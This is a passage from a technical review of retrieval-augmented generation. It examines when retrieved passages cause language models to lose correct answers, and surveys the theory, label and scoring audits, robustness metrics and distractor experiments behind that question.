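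Kawada and Kellis use a 1967 result by the statistician I. J. Good as their standard of rationality. It holds that someone who reasons correctly can't expect to do worse by receiving free information. This is true only on average, so even a perfectly rational model would sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one after reading a misleading passage.

Training might teach a model when to rely on memory and when to rely on its prompt. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified system that chooses between a memorized answer and one copied from examples in its prompt. Memorized answers improve as the system sees the same input more often in training, while the accuracy of copied answers is limited by how many of the examples are misleading. A system that picks the source with the lower expected error will therefore use memory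 for common inputs and the prompt for rare ones. Small models trained on artificial data and on images of handwritten characters behaved similarly. If RAG models learned a similar rule, they would tend to keep familiar facts and defer to the passage on obscure ones, which would make retention higher than gain.

### A token-level theory of benefit and harm

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask whether passages help or harm the prediction of each token, whereas the calculations so far treat each answer as a single choice.

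They assume that a model infers a hidden "concept", written z, from its prompt. A concept is roughly a subject or pattern that determines how a text is likely to continue. The retrieved passages R share one concept, z*. If s is the question and the answer so far, the probability of the next token x is:

p(x | R, s) = p(x | R, s, z*) p(z* | R, s) + ∫ p(x | R, s, z) p(z | R, s) dz

The integral covers every concept except z*. Xu and colleagues interpret it as the model's own knowledge and the part with z* as the contribution of the passages, so the prediction is a fusion of two probability distributions.

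How much each part counts depends on how well the different concepts predict the passages. By Bayes' rule, the weight of another concept z relative to z* is multiplied by exp(v), where v is approximately:

v(z) ≈ −[KL(p_R ‖ p(·|z)) − KL(p_R ‖ p(·|z*))]

Here p_R is the distribution of words in the passages, the one a model would learn if it trained only on them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q). It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as Q becomes worse at predicting what P produces.

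Xu and colleagues treat KL(p_R ‖ p(·|z)), which they call "distribution completion", as the benefit. It is large when the model's own concepts predict the passages badly, which suggests that the passages contain something new. They treat KL(p_R ‖ p(·|z*)), which they call "distribution contradiction", as the harm. It is large when the model predicts the passages badly even when using the passages' concept, which they attribute to a conflict with what the model learned in training.

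If the benefit is 3 and the harm is 1, the relative weight of the model's own concept is multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.14, so the passages dominate. If the benefit is 1 and the harm is 3, the weight is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, so the model's own knowledge dominates.

These formulas don't include the correct answer, so a large divergence counts as a benefit only if we assume the passages are close to the truth. A false claim that is new to the model, like the one in the edited *Tomb Raider* passage, can also produce a large divergence. The theory is therefore better at describing which source will have more influence than which one is right.

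The derivation also needs simplifying assumptions. It treats text as the output of a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends on an unseen state and each state depends only on the one before it. Every token must have at least a minimum probability in some state, and a clear marker must separate the passages. The passages are then approximately independent of one another once the concept is known.

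### From the theory to a decoding rule

Xu and colleagues use the theory to choose between two tokens without knowing the right answer. Under their rule, the benefit of the passages outweighs the harm when the model's prediction with passages is closer to the distribution of the passages (distance D) than to its prediction without them (distance M).

The proof of this rule has gaps. It relies on a lower and an upper limit on D both falling as benefit minus harm rises, but the lower limit can rise instead. Apart from a constant, the lower limit is exp(harm − benefit) − √(2 × harm). With the benefit at 2, reducing the harm from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this limit from −0.78 to −0.30. The proof also assumes that if benefit equals harm, the two distributions being compared with the passages must be identical, but two distributions can be equally far from a third without being the same. The rule is therefore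 a plausible heuristic, and the case for it depends on how well it works.

The resulting method, Tok-RAG, runs the model with and without passages in parallel. When the two versions predict different tokens, it does the following:

1. It finds the layer of the network where the passages begin to change the predicted words. In the 32 layers of Llama 2-7B, this happens at around layer 23 or 24.
2. It estimates the distribution of the passages from the attention that each retrieved token receives at that layer, and from how similar the token is to the word that gains most in the later layers.
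3. It converts all three distributions into average word vectors and measures which of the other two is closer to the prediction with passages.
4. It keeps the token predicted with passages if the passages are at least as close as the closed-book prediction, and otherwise keeps the closed-book token. Both versions then continue from the chosen token.

The rule measures how much the passages change the prediction. If an irrelevant passage changes it only slightly, Tok-RAG can restore the closed-book token. But a convincing false passage may change it a lot, and the rule would then keep the wrong token.

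### Tests of the rule

Xu and colleagues first tested whether the rule identified when passages helped. They cut sentences short and had three models predict the next token with and without passages. They kept only the cases where exactly one of a model's two predictions was right. They report the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen helped token above a randomly chosen harmed one. Random guessing would give 50%.

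The rule scored between 58% and 82% across three models and four datasets, and it beat every alternative based on the model's confidence or consistency. Its best result was with Llama 2-7B on Wikipedia text, where it scored 82%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. On Natural Questions it scored 58%, 59% and 71% with the three models, less than 2 points above the best alternative each time. Its advantage was therefore small on the kind of short factual question where the main concern is that the model will lose answers it already knew.

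A separate test varied the share of irrelevant passages, all of which had ranked in the retriever's top ten, and measured the accuracy of Llama 2-7B's whole answers. The table shows the two extremes, in percent correct.

| Questions | Irrelevant passages | Standard RAG | Tok-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | All | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| | None | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| WebQuestions | All | 23.9 | 32.9 |
| | None | 53.1 | 57.3 |
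| SQuAD | All | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| | None | 67.2 | 68.1 |

Tok-RAG also beat five other methods, some of which retrain the model or filter the passages, at all six noise levels on all three datasets. It used 24 GB of memory, compared with 17.5 GB for standard RAG, and took about 15% longer.

Tok-RAG's improvement of 1 to 4 points without irrelevant passages fits the idea that even relevant passages sometimes mislead a model. But these results don't include closed-book accuracy or separate questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't, so they don't show whether Tok-RAG recovered answers the model already knew. Combining two predictions can also correct some errors whatever their cause. Comparing Tok-RAG with a version that kept the more confident of the two tokens would show how much the theory adds to the accuracy of whole answers.

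### Limits on what theory can establish

The token-level theory assumes that a model updates its beliefs about a hidden concept by Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this assumption in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and simple artificial data in which the order of the observations carried no information. If a Bayesian model fills in missing observations with its own guesses, its predictions shouldn't change on average, because the guesses add no information. The language models passed this test over short runs of guesses, but their predictions drifted over longer ones.

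These experiments didn't use retrieved documents, so they don't refute the theory for RAG, but they show that its starting assumption can fail even in simple cases. Other proofs cover settings still further from real systems. For instance, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) derive their error bounds for linear regression and represent retrieved texts as noisy examples.

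The deference calculation only counts outcomes, so it needs no assumptions about how a model works internally, but it also can't distinguish between passages that lack the answer, misreadings and scoring errors, all of which lower c.

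## Audits of relevance labels and answer scoring

Scoring and labeling errors, which are unrelated to a model's preference for supplied text, can also make a right answer appear to turn wrong. The scoring may reject a correct answer, in which case the passage did no harm. Or a passage marked relevant may not contain the answer, in which case it may have made the model's answer worse, but it wasn't good evidence.

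Even a few such errors could matter, because passages cause few losses of correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B on 2,837 questions from Natural Questions. The model answered 1,028 correctly without a passage, but no longer answered 80 of those correctly when it received the human-annotated passages.

### Sufficient context

Joren and colleagues introduced the term "sufficient context" to separate errors due to missing information from errors that models make despite having it. A context is sufficient if it has enough information to give a plausible answer, meaning one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Because the definition requires only that such an answer exists, a rater can apply it without an answer key. An entailment test, by contrast, checks whether the text supports a particular answer. A text that clearly answers the question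 can fail that test if the key is wrong or refers to someone else with the same name.

The definition allows false answers for the same reason. To exclude them, a rater would need to know the true answers, and any mistakes in the answer key would carry over into the labels.

A reader may combine facts from the text but may not add missing ones. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to say where Bob was born unless the text also states that all her children were born there. Text that contradicts itself without resolving the contradiction is insufficient.

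To label many texts as sufficient or insufficient, Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. Checking only whether the text contained an answer from the key matched them in 81%. Of the texts that passed this check, 13% were insufficient, and the check missed 24% of the sufficient texts. Word matching is therefore only a rough way to identify passages that support an answer.

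The automatic rater found insufficient context for 55.4% of 500 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions with 20 text snippets each. All 500 came from the part of the dataset labeled answerable. Even in FreshQA, which lists hand-picked web pages for each question, the context was insufficient in 22.6% of cases. The rater had an error rate of about 7% on its own test, so these shares are approximate, but they are still large.

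Models also made errors when the context was sufficient. The next table gives results, in percent, for 2024 systems on the human-labeled cases with sufficient context.

| Model | Wrong | Declined to answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 11.1 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 4.8 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 1.6 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 4.8 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 3.2 | 71.4 |

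There were only about 63 such cases, so Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14.3% is nine questions. The table doesn't separate known questions from unknown ones, so these errors aren't necessarily losses. When Joren and colleagues examined errors of this kind, they found that some texts contradicted the answer key and some models failed to combine facts or do arithmetic. In many cases they couldn't determine the cause.

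Newer models still make such errors. The eleven models that Astaraki and colleagues tested in 2026 missed almost a third of their chemistry questions even when given the source paragraphs. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorted 2,588 failures by four small models that had received a passage containing the answer. For the largest model, with 7 billion weights, 61% of the failures had no meaningful overlap with the passage and 24% were refusals. Partial answers and wordy correct ones made up only 7% to 8% of errors. The sorting was automated, and the results may not hold for larger models, but the results suggest that unfair scoring explains only a small part of these failures and that most of the wrong answers weren't copied from the passage.

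### Passages that don't support their labels

Zhang and colleagues took Natural Questions and TriviaQA from KILT, a benchmark that links several datasets to one copy of Wikipedia. KILT's makers hired people to find more evidence for Natural Questions, which raised the average from 1 to 1.57 pages per question. But Zhang and colleagues worked with 100-word passages, and a passage may not answer a question even if the page it comes from does. The term "human-annotated" also doesn't fit TriviaQA well, because its makers collected its evidence documents automatically.

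In *DAPR*, Wang, Reimers and Gurevych (2023) read 1,031 pairs from Natural Questions, each made up of a question and a passage marked as relevant to it. The pairs covered 895 questions on which four search methods had all failed. In 66 pairs, the passage didn't answer the question at all. For 479 questions, none of the marked passages could be understood on its own.

One of these questions is who gave a speech to the Democratic National Convention in 1984. The marked passage describes a well-received keynote speech by Governor Mario Cuomo, but only the page title identifies the event. A model given the passage without the title has to guess that the speech was at the convention.

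The 479 questions are 13% of the 3,610 in the test set. The true share is probably higher, because Wang and colleagues didn't check the questions where search succeeded. The rate of plainly wrong labels, about 6%, may be lower on those easier questions.

Labels based on word matching have a similar problem. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) examined 20 questions for which a highly ranked passage contained an accepted answer. In 30% of these cases, the passage gave no evidence for the answer.

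Text can also be out of date. Hoshi, Miyashita and colleagues (2023) note in *RaLLe* that KILT's copy of Wikipedia dates from August 1, 2019. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City, and a model gives the figure in the passage instead of a more recent one it has learned. The passage seems to help if the answer key has the old figure and to do harm if someone has updated the key, even though the model's behavior is identical.

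### Ambiguous questions and incomplete answer keys

The population question comes from Natural Questions and has no single answer because it doesn't specify a date. *Progressively Pretrained Dense Corpus Index for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) cites it as an example of ambiguity, along with "When did Justice League come out in Canada?", which could refer to more than one *Justice League*. Of 50 errors that two retrieval systems shared, 16% involved ambiguous questions and 14% involved faulty annotation. One cause of faulty annotation is that annotators saw only one document per question, so the answer key can omit correct answers found in other documents.

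Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) carried out the most detailed audit of answers, in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. They collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems to 301 of the questions. Two people judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. The judges accepted 493 answers that matched none of the answers in the key.

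About half of these answers differed from the answer key only in wording. Another 21% answered questions with many possible answers, and 15% were more or less specific than the key. Most of the rest involved ambiguous questions or wrong keys. For a question about an earlier name of Beijing, for example, the key listed "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct. For a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico, it listed "K'iche" instead of "Mestizos".

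An incomplete answer key can make a passage look harmful. If the key lists only "Peking", and a model answers "Peking" by itself but "Jicheng" after reading about the city's early history, the second answer is marked wrong although both are right. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the key gave a date of death as "13 August 1896" and word matching rejected "August 13, 1896". A model that gave the first form from memory and copied the second from a passage would therefore appear to do worse with the passage. These are single examples, so they show that such scoring errors are possible but not how common they are.

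### Substring matching and long answers

Zhang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted answer, so extra words did not lower the score. A response that names several candidates, as GPT-3's closed-book answer about *The Faculty* did, has more chances to be marked correct. If passages lead a model to give shorter answers, its score can fall even if its knowledge is unchanged.

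Hoshi and colleagues scored the same answers under two rules. The table shows the results for Llama 2-70B on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Passages in the prompt | Exact match with the key | Contains an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 37.4 |
| 5 found by BM25 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| 5 found by a dense retriever | 36.4 | 48.8 |

BM25's passages raised accuracy by 6 points under the first rule, which requires a response to match an accepted answer, and lowered it by 3 under the second, which only requires the response to contain one. Without passages, 17.8% of responses contained an accepted answer plus other words, compared with 9.0% with BM25's passages. The dense retriever found much better passages and raised accuracy under both rules.

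Exact match can exaggerate the benefit of retrieved passages because it rejects correct answers written as full sentences. In the audit by Kamalloo and colleagues, OpenAI's InstructGPT, answering closed-book with no examples in its prompt, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% when people judged its answers, a gain of 58.8 points. The systems that read passages gained only 13 to 22 points.

Extra words in an answer can be guesses or harmless detail. Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *ZeroSearch* that a model rewarded for matching the answer key learned to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. In *SanSi* (2026), by contrast, a model learned to write answers twice as long as before. Its exact match score fell from 32.5% to 9.6%, but a grader accepted about 37% of its answers both before and after the change.

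Small changes to a matching rule can also change measured accuracy. When *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) stopped accepting answers that matched only part of a reference answer, the scores of three versions of a small Llama model fell by 0.3, 1.2 and 1.5 points. These drops are close in size to the losses Zhang and colleagues measured, 1% to 3% of all questions.

### Language models as judges

A judge model can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently from the answer key. On MuSiQue questions with sufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% by substring matching and 74% by Joren and colleagues' judge model. The judge also rejected a response that matched the answer key by accident. When asked for Amazon Prime Video's most watched premiere, a model had described a series about "the forging of the Rings of Power" without answering the question.

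Judges seem harder to fool with lists of guesses. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) prompted models to write vague answers or include several candidates, but judges gave these responses lower scores. Yes-or-no verdicts were more robust to these tactics than scores on a continuous scale.

But judges make their own mistakes. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3-14B rejected 16.6% of correct answers and accepted 10.3% of wrong ones, even when it was given the reference answers. Suppose such a judge scores a model that is right on half of all questions, and a passage changes only the wording of the model's answers. If the judge's errors on the two wordings are independent, the measured retention rate is 75%, although no answer got worse. In practice, many errors would repeat across both wordings, so the false loss would be smaller.

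The choice of judge can also change the result of a comparison. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found that two models differed in how often they added claims to their answers, but the difference disappeared when a stronger judge scored the same answers.

### A score for helpful and distracting passages

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* replaces the usual relevance label with one that depends on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judges whether a passage contains the information needed to answer the question. The tested model then receives the passage alone, with an instruction to decline if the information is insufficient. The passage's score is:

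u = R × (1 − P(the model declines))

R is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for any other. When the model is likely to answer from a passage, the passage scores close to 1 if it is relevant and close to −1 if it is a distractor.

The paper's metric, UDCG, combines the scores of k passages:

UDCG = σ((sum of positive scores + γ × sum of negative scores) / k)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ is usually 1/3. Suppose one of five passages is relevant and scores 0.9, one distractor scores −0.8, and the other three score 0. UDCG is then about 0.532. With a weaker distractor that scores −0.1, it rises to 0.543. A standard measure that counts only relevant passages would give both sets the same score.

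To test the metric, the researchers gave six models ten different sets of five passages for each question. They ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, refusals next and wrong answers last, and compared this ranking with the one each metric produced. The paper reports a gain in correlation of up to 36%. Averaged over the thirty combinations of model and dataset, the correlation rose 18%, from 0.54 with nDCG, a common measure, to 0.64 with this metric. A version that also learned weights for each position did no better on average.

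The metric never gives a relevant passage a negative score, so it can't measure harm from one. The researchers assume that a model given only a relevant passage either answers correctly or declines, and they saw no exceptions in preliminary experiments. This is some evidence that strictly checked passages rarely mislead a model on their own, although the researchers give no count.

In the main results, Llama 3.3 70B answered 80.2% of questions correctly, declined 16.7% and got 3.0% wrong when given five passages chosen for relevance and low distraction. With passages chosen by relevance alone, it got 9.5% wrong. Since 13% of the questions had no relevant passage, some of these errors should not be attributed to relevant passages.

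### What to check before calling a loss over-reliance

An audit of a right-to-wrong change needs to establish several facts:

1. **The model knew the answer.** It should give the same correct answer without a passage when the question is reworded.
2. **The new answer is wrong.** People should judge both answers without knowing which one followed a passage, and should be free to accept correct answers missing from the key. More than one person should judge each answer, since the two annotators in the audit by Kamalloo and colleagues disagreed on 13.6% of cases.
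3. **The text in the prompt supports an answer.** The auditor should read the exact excerpt, check whether it is sufficient, and check whether its answer is true for the date and meaning of the question.
4. **The prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge.** In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model correctly named a team that Colin Kaepernick played for, but replied "Not enough information" when retrieval missed the answer. Its instructions had told it to answer only from the context.
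5. **The error came from the text.** If the model repeated a false answer from the passage, it followed the text over correct knowledge. If the passage gave the right answer clearly, the model misread or ignored it. If the wrong answer appears nowhere in the passage, as with Avellan in the *Faculty* example, a test with neutral text is needed to show whether the passage caused the change.

The audit should also cover answers that didn't become wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected an answer key by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. This finds mistakes efficiently but leaves the overall error rate unknown. Checking only Llama's 80 lost answers would have a similar bias, because corrections could only make the loss smaller. Checking a random sample of the 948 answers it kept could reveal losses that the scoring missed, such as a wrong response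 scored as correct because it contained an accepted name.

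## Comparisons using passages from real retrieval systems

A working RAG system fills the prompt with whatever its retriever ranks highest, rather than with evidence picked by an annotator, so a passage that contains the answer usually arrives with several that don't. When the model then gets a question wrong whose answer it knows, the cause may be the relevant passage, the text around it, or the longer prompt. Comparing answers with and without retrieval measures the combined effect, which is what users experience. To separate the causes, researchers have to keep the relevant passage fixed and change what surrounds it.

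### How often retrieval makes an answer worse

The current version of the study by Cao and colleagues compares the two conditions for 11 models on 1,891 items. The items include 500 questions each from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA (multi-step questions about Wikipedia), 200 customer-support questions from WixQA, and 191 scientific claims from SciFact-Open that the model must accept or reject. The models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several open Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, all less capable than the best systems of late 2026.

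Each model answered every item without documents and then under 36 retrieval conditions. These combined two retrievers, six prompt sizes from 5 to 100 documents, and three document orders (the retriever's own, its reverse, and one chosen by a second ranking model). For the question-answering sets, the standard prompt with documents adds only the documents and a remark that they might be useful. The comparison therefore largely avoids the problem of instructions that forbid a model to use its own knowledge.

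The study compares retrieval with closed-book answers mainly by the no-degradation rate (NDR), the share of trials in which the answer with documents scores at least as high as the answer without them.

Two other measures compare retrieval conditions only with each other. Retrieval size robustness is the share of trials in which the model scores at least as well with a larger set of documents as with every smaller set. Retrieval order robustness is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the score across the three orders, so it reaches 100% when order makes no difference. A model could score perfectly on both and still miss many questions it can answer without retrieval, if it missed the same ones every time.

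All 11 models scored above 75% on all three measures. GPT-5 was generally the most robust on short answers, although the smaller GPT-5 mini beat it on MS MARCO. Cao and colleagues contrast these results with the much worse ones from earlier tests that used artificial misleading documents.

Robustness was much lower on WixQA, where answers are long, partly because of how the study scores them. Each answer's score is the share of the reference answer's word pairs that it contains, so two equally good answers rarely score the same. Even if documents had no effect, random variation would make the answer with documents score lower about half the time, giving a no-degradation rate of about 50%.

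The same reasoning gives a baseline for size robustness. If scores varied at random and never tied, the second prompt size would beat the first in half of cases, the third would beat both earlier ones in a third of cases, and so on, for an average of 29% over the five comparisons. On a sample of 50 WixQA questions, the models scored about 47%, whether the scoring used word pairs or judge models that counted the facts each answer covered. That is clearly better than chance, but adding documents still often made a long answer worse than one the model had given with fewer.

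### Why a high rate can hide losses

When answers are simply right or wrong, retrieval degrades an answer only if the model was right without documents and wrong with them. The no-degradation rate is then:

NDR = 1 − k(1 − r)

As before, k is closed-book accuracy and r is the retention rate, here averaged over the retrieval conditions. The formula doesn't apply to WixQA because WixQA gives partial scores. The table shows what two seemingly high retention rates mean for models with different amounts of knowledge.

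| Closed-book accuracy (k) | Known answers lost if NDR is 95% | Known answers lost if NDR is 90% | Lowest possible NDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 35% | 14% | 29% | 65% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 6% | 13% | 20% |

If a model answers half the questions correctly without documents and scores 90%, it has lost a fifth of its correct answers. A model that answers only 20% correctly without documents can't score below 80%, even if the documents make it get all of those wrong. A score above 75% is therefore a weak guarantee for a model that answers few questions correctly on its own. It is also a weak guarantee for accept-or-reject claims, because a model that guessed at random both with and without documents would score 75%.

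The measure also favors models with lower closed-book accuracy. With a retention rate of 90%, a model scores 97% if its closed-book accuracy is 30%, but only 93% if it is 70%. The more accurate model looks less robust only because it had more correct answers to lose.

A model that is always wrong can look perfectly robust, so Cao and colleagues add a score that multiplies the geometric mean of the three measures by the model's average accuracy with documents. This corrects the ranking of poor models. Reporting k and r for each dataset would also show whether a model lost answers it knew or failed to gain new ones, which a single score can't do.

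Some of the measured losses may also have causes other than the documents. The study ran each condition once, and the commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. The three judge models that checked answers without a matching string agreed in 91.8% of pairwise comparisons, so scoring errors are also possible.

One of the study's experiments suggests that a small change to the prompt can change a model's answers. Cao and colleagues gave the models a search tool and let them decide whether to call it. In one setup, Claude and Gemini models called it over 99% of the time, Qwen3-4B 87% of the time and GPT-5 only 33% of the time. A model that skips the search sees no documents, so its answer should match its closed-book answer. Yet the robustness of the GPT and Qwen models fell in this condition. Cao and colleagues suspect that the tool's description in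 the prompt alone changed the answers. If they are right, these models lost known answers without reading any passage, and a second closed-book test would detect this effect.

### Draft answers, reasoning and the place of the documents

Cao and colleagues also tried giving each model its own closed-book answer along with the documents, presented as a previous answer it could revise. This made most models modestly more robust, apparently because the draft anchored their answers, but they also made less use of the documents. For every model family except Claude, the best accuracy at any prompt size was lower than with the standard prompt, and Llama 3.3-70B's average accuracy fell sharply. A draft seems to help models keep the right answers they already had but gain fewer new ones, which does more harm than good wherever documents add many more right answers than they remove.

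Turning reasoning off or down to its minimum had a larger effect on some models. The GPT and Qwen models lost accuracy and robustness on HotpotQA, as expected for questions that need several steps. They also became much less robust on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where one passage can be enough. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these models depend too much on written reasoning, even for simple retrieval tasks.

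The Qwen3 models in the study comparing human-annotated passages with no passage ran with reasoning off, so their losses of 3% to 14% of known answers might have been smaller with reasoning on. The size of the difference is unknown because the two studies used different passages.

Where the documents appeared in the prompt also mattered. The researchers forced the models to call a dummy search tool and returned the same documents as its result. Claude models were consistently more accurate and more robust with this setup than when the documents appeared in the user's message. A measured loss therefore depends on the model and the prompt as well as the documents.

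To estimate how much perfect robustness to added documents would improve accuracy, Cao and colleagues kept each model's best answer to each question across all document orders and all prompt sizes up to a given size. Average accuracy rose by 8 points for GPT-5 and by 15 for Qwen3-4B, which almost caught up with GPT-5. These figures overstate the benefit because the method also counts lucky guesses. At 100 documents, it uses the answer key to pick the best of 18 attempts per retriever.

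### Famous and obscure subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* describes the best-known pattern in when retrieval helps. Mallen and colleagues sorted questions by their subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Without retrieved passages, models did far better on popular subjects, and larger models improved mainly on those. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, GPT-3 scored 19% and a much smaller model with 6 billion weights scored 15%.

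On these obscure questions, retrieval let a model with only 2.7 billion weights beat the much larger GPT-3, which had no retrieved passage. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did at least as well without a passage as with one. The condition for a net loss predicts this when closed-book accuracy is high, so the same retriever can help on obscure subjects and hurt on famous ones.

In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with somewhat newer models and several retrievers. One of these, also called RPDR, was a dense retriever they had trained on generated questions about obscure subjects. The table shows the percentage of PopQA answers that exactly matched the answer key.

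| Model | Passages | Obscure | Middle | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | 22.7 | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| | BM25 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| | Contriever (dense) | 29.7 | 41.5 | 52.7 |
| | RPDR (dense) | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 11.9 | 21.6 | 29.9 |
| | BM25 | 24.7 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| | Contriever (dense) | 23.7 | 34.9 | 39.1 |
| | RPDR (dense) | 29.8 | 34.7 | 41.8 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about popular subjects fell 7.7 points when it was given BM25's passages. It must have missed at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly without passages, and more if the passages also corrected some of its wrong answers. With passages from either dense retriever, its accuracy on the same questions rose about 2 points. Llama 3, which answered far fewer questions correctly without passages, improved in every comparison.

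The difference between retrievers reflects the quality of the passages they found. For popular subjects, BM25's top ten passages included an accepted answer 54% of the time, compared with 80% for Contriever's. A model has more correct answers to lose on popular subjects, but whether it loses any depends heavily on the passages. Even when retrieval is good, GPT-3.5 benefits less from it on popular subjects, where RPDR's passages added 2 points, compared with 19 on obscure ones.

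Retrievers can easily confuse the names of obscure subjects. For a question about where Pope John XIX was born (Rome), Contriever's top-ranked passage was about John X of Antioch, who was born in Latakia, Syria. A model that knows nothing about John XIX has little basis for rejecting this passage, but it wouldn't have known the right answer without the passage either.

Newer models know more than GPT-3.5, but their knowledge still depends on how well known a subject is. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided 600 subjects into three equal groups by popularity, measured by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. It reports that GPT-5.4's recall, roughly the share of recorded facts it could state, was 34% for the two less popular groups and 47% for the most popular one. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose similarly, from 35% to 47%.

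The models in this experiment received no passages, so it doesn't show whether retrieval still harms answers about famous subjects. It does suggest that the condition behind the old finding persists, since these models still know more about well-known subjects than obscure ones and so have more correct answers that a passage could change. But GPT-5.4's precision, the share of its statements that were correct, fell from 69% to 62% as subjects became better known. The model's own answer about a famous subject therefore doesn't necessarily deserve more trust than a passage.

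### What a distracting passage costs

Researchers can measure the effect of surrounding text by adding another passage to a prompt that contains only the relevant one. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Distracting Effect*, using passages chosen for how strongly they mislead. They scored each irrelevant passage by its distracting effect, the probability that a model given only that passage answers instead of declining. The retrieval metric UDCG subtracts the same probability. When the model already knows the answer, this measure can mislabel it as distracted, because it may have ignored the passage and answered correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the measure to rank passages for the same question, where the model's knowledge should affect every score about equally.

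A passage counted as a hard distractor if its effect was above 0.8 and as a weak one if its effect was below 0.2. For questions from Natural Questions, the prompt contained the human-annotated passage and one distractor. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

| Model | Relevant passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from the hard distractor |
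|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

The weak distractors roughly control for the effect of adding any second passage. Llama 3.3-70B lost 1 point with a weak distractor and 6 with a hard one, so most of the 6-point loss came from what the passage contained. The smallest models lost 3 to 5 points even with weak distractors.

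One example question is which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. Falcon 3-3B answered correctly when a weak distractor followed that passage. When the second passage instead explicitly denied that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, calling this a misconception, the model gave that film as its answer. Llama 3.3-70B was much less susceptible to this distractor, with a distracting effect of only 0.04.

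Models usually differ less than this on a single passage. Across many passages, the scores from different models correlated strongly, so a passage that misled one model tended to mislead the others. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction depends mostly on the passage rather than the model. However, all seven models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and stronger models might not share their weaknesses.

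The study also found that the irrelevant passages returned by a better retriever can be more distracting. The irrelevant passages that a retriever ranked highest were the most distracting, and after a second ranking step, those near the top were even more so. This is probably because irrelevant passages rank highly when they resemble an answer, and that resemblance also misleads the model. A better retriever also finds more relevant passages, so it can still improve answers overall.

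These losses measure how much worse a model uses good evidence when misleading text accompanies it. They don't measure how the relevant passage affected answers the model already knew, because the study has no closed-book condition. A typical retrieved passage should cause a smaller loss, because the study selected its hard distractors for their strength and used a language model to write some of them.

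### Length without distraction

A longer prompt might reduce accuracy even if the added text isn't misleading. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting filler between the information a model needed and the question. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming, and adding up three of fifty listed numbers. The researchers separately asked the models to recite the needed information word for word, to check that they could still find it.

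Du and colleagues added 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays to prompts as filler. Llama 3.1-8B could still recite the needed text exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, about as often as with a short prompt, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24%. When the researchers replaced the essays with blank space, both open models in the study still did worse on every task at that length. The problem remained when they moved the blank space to the start of the prompt, which put the evidence directly before the question.

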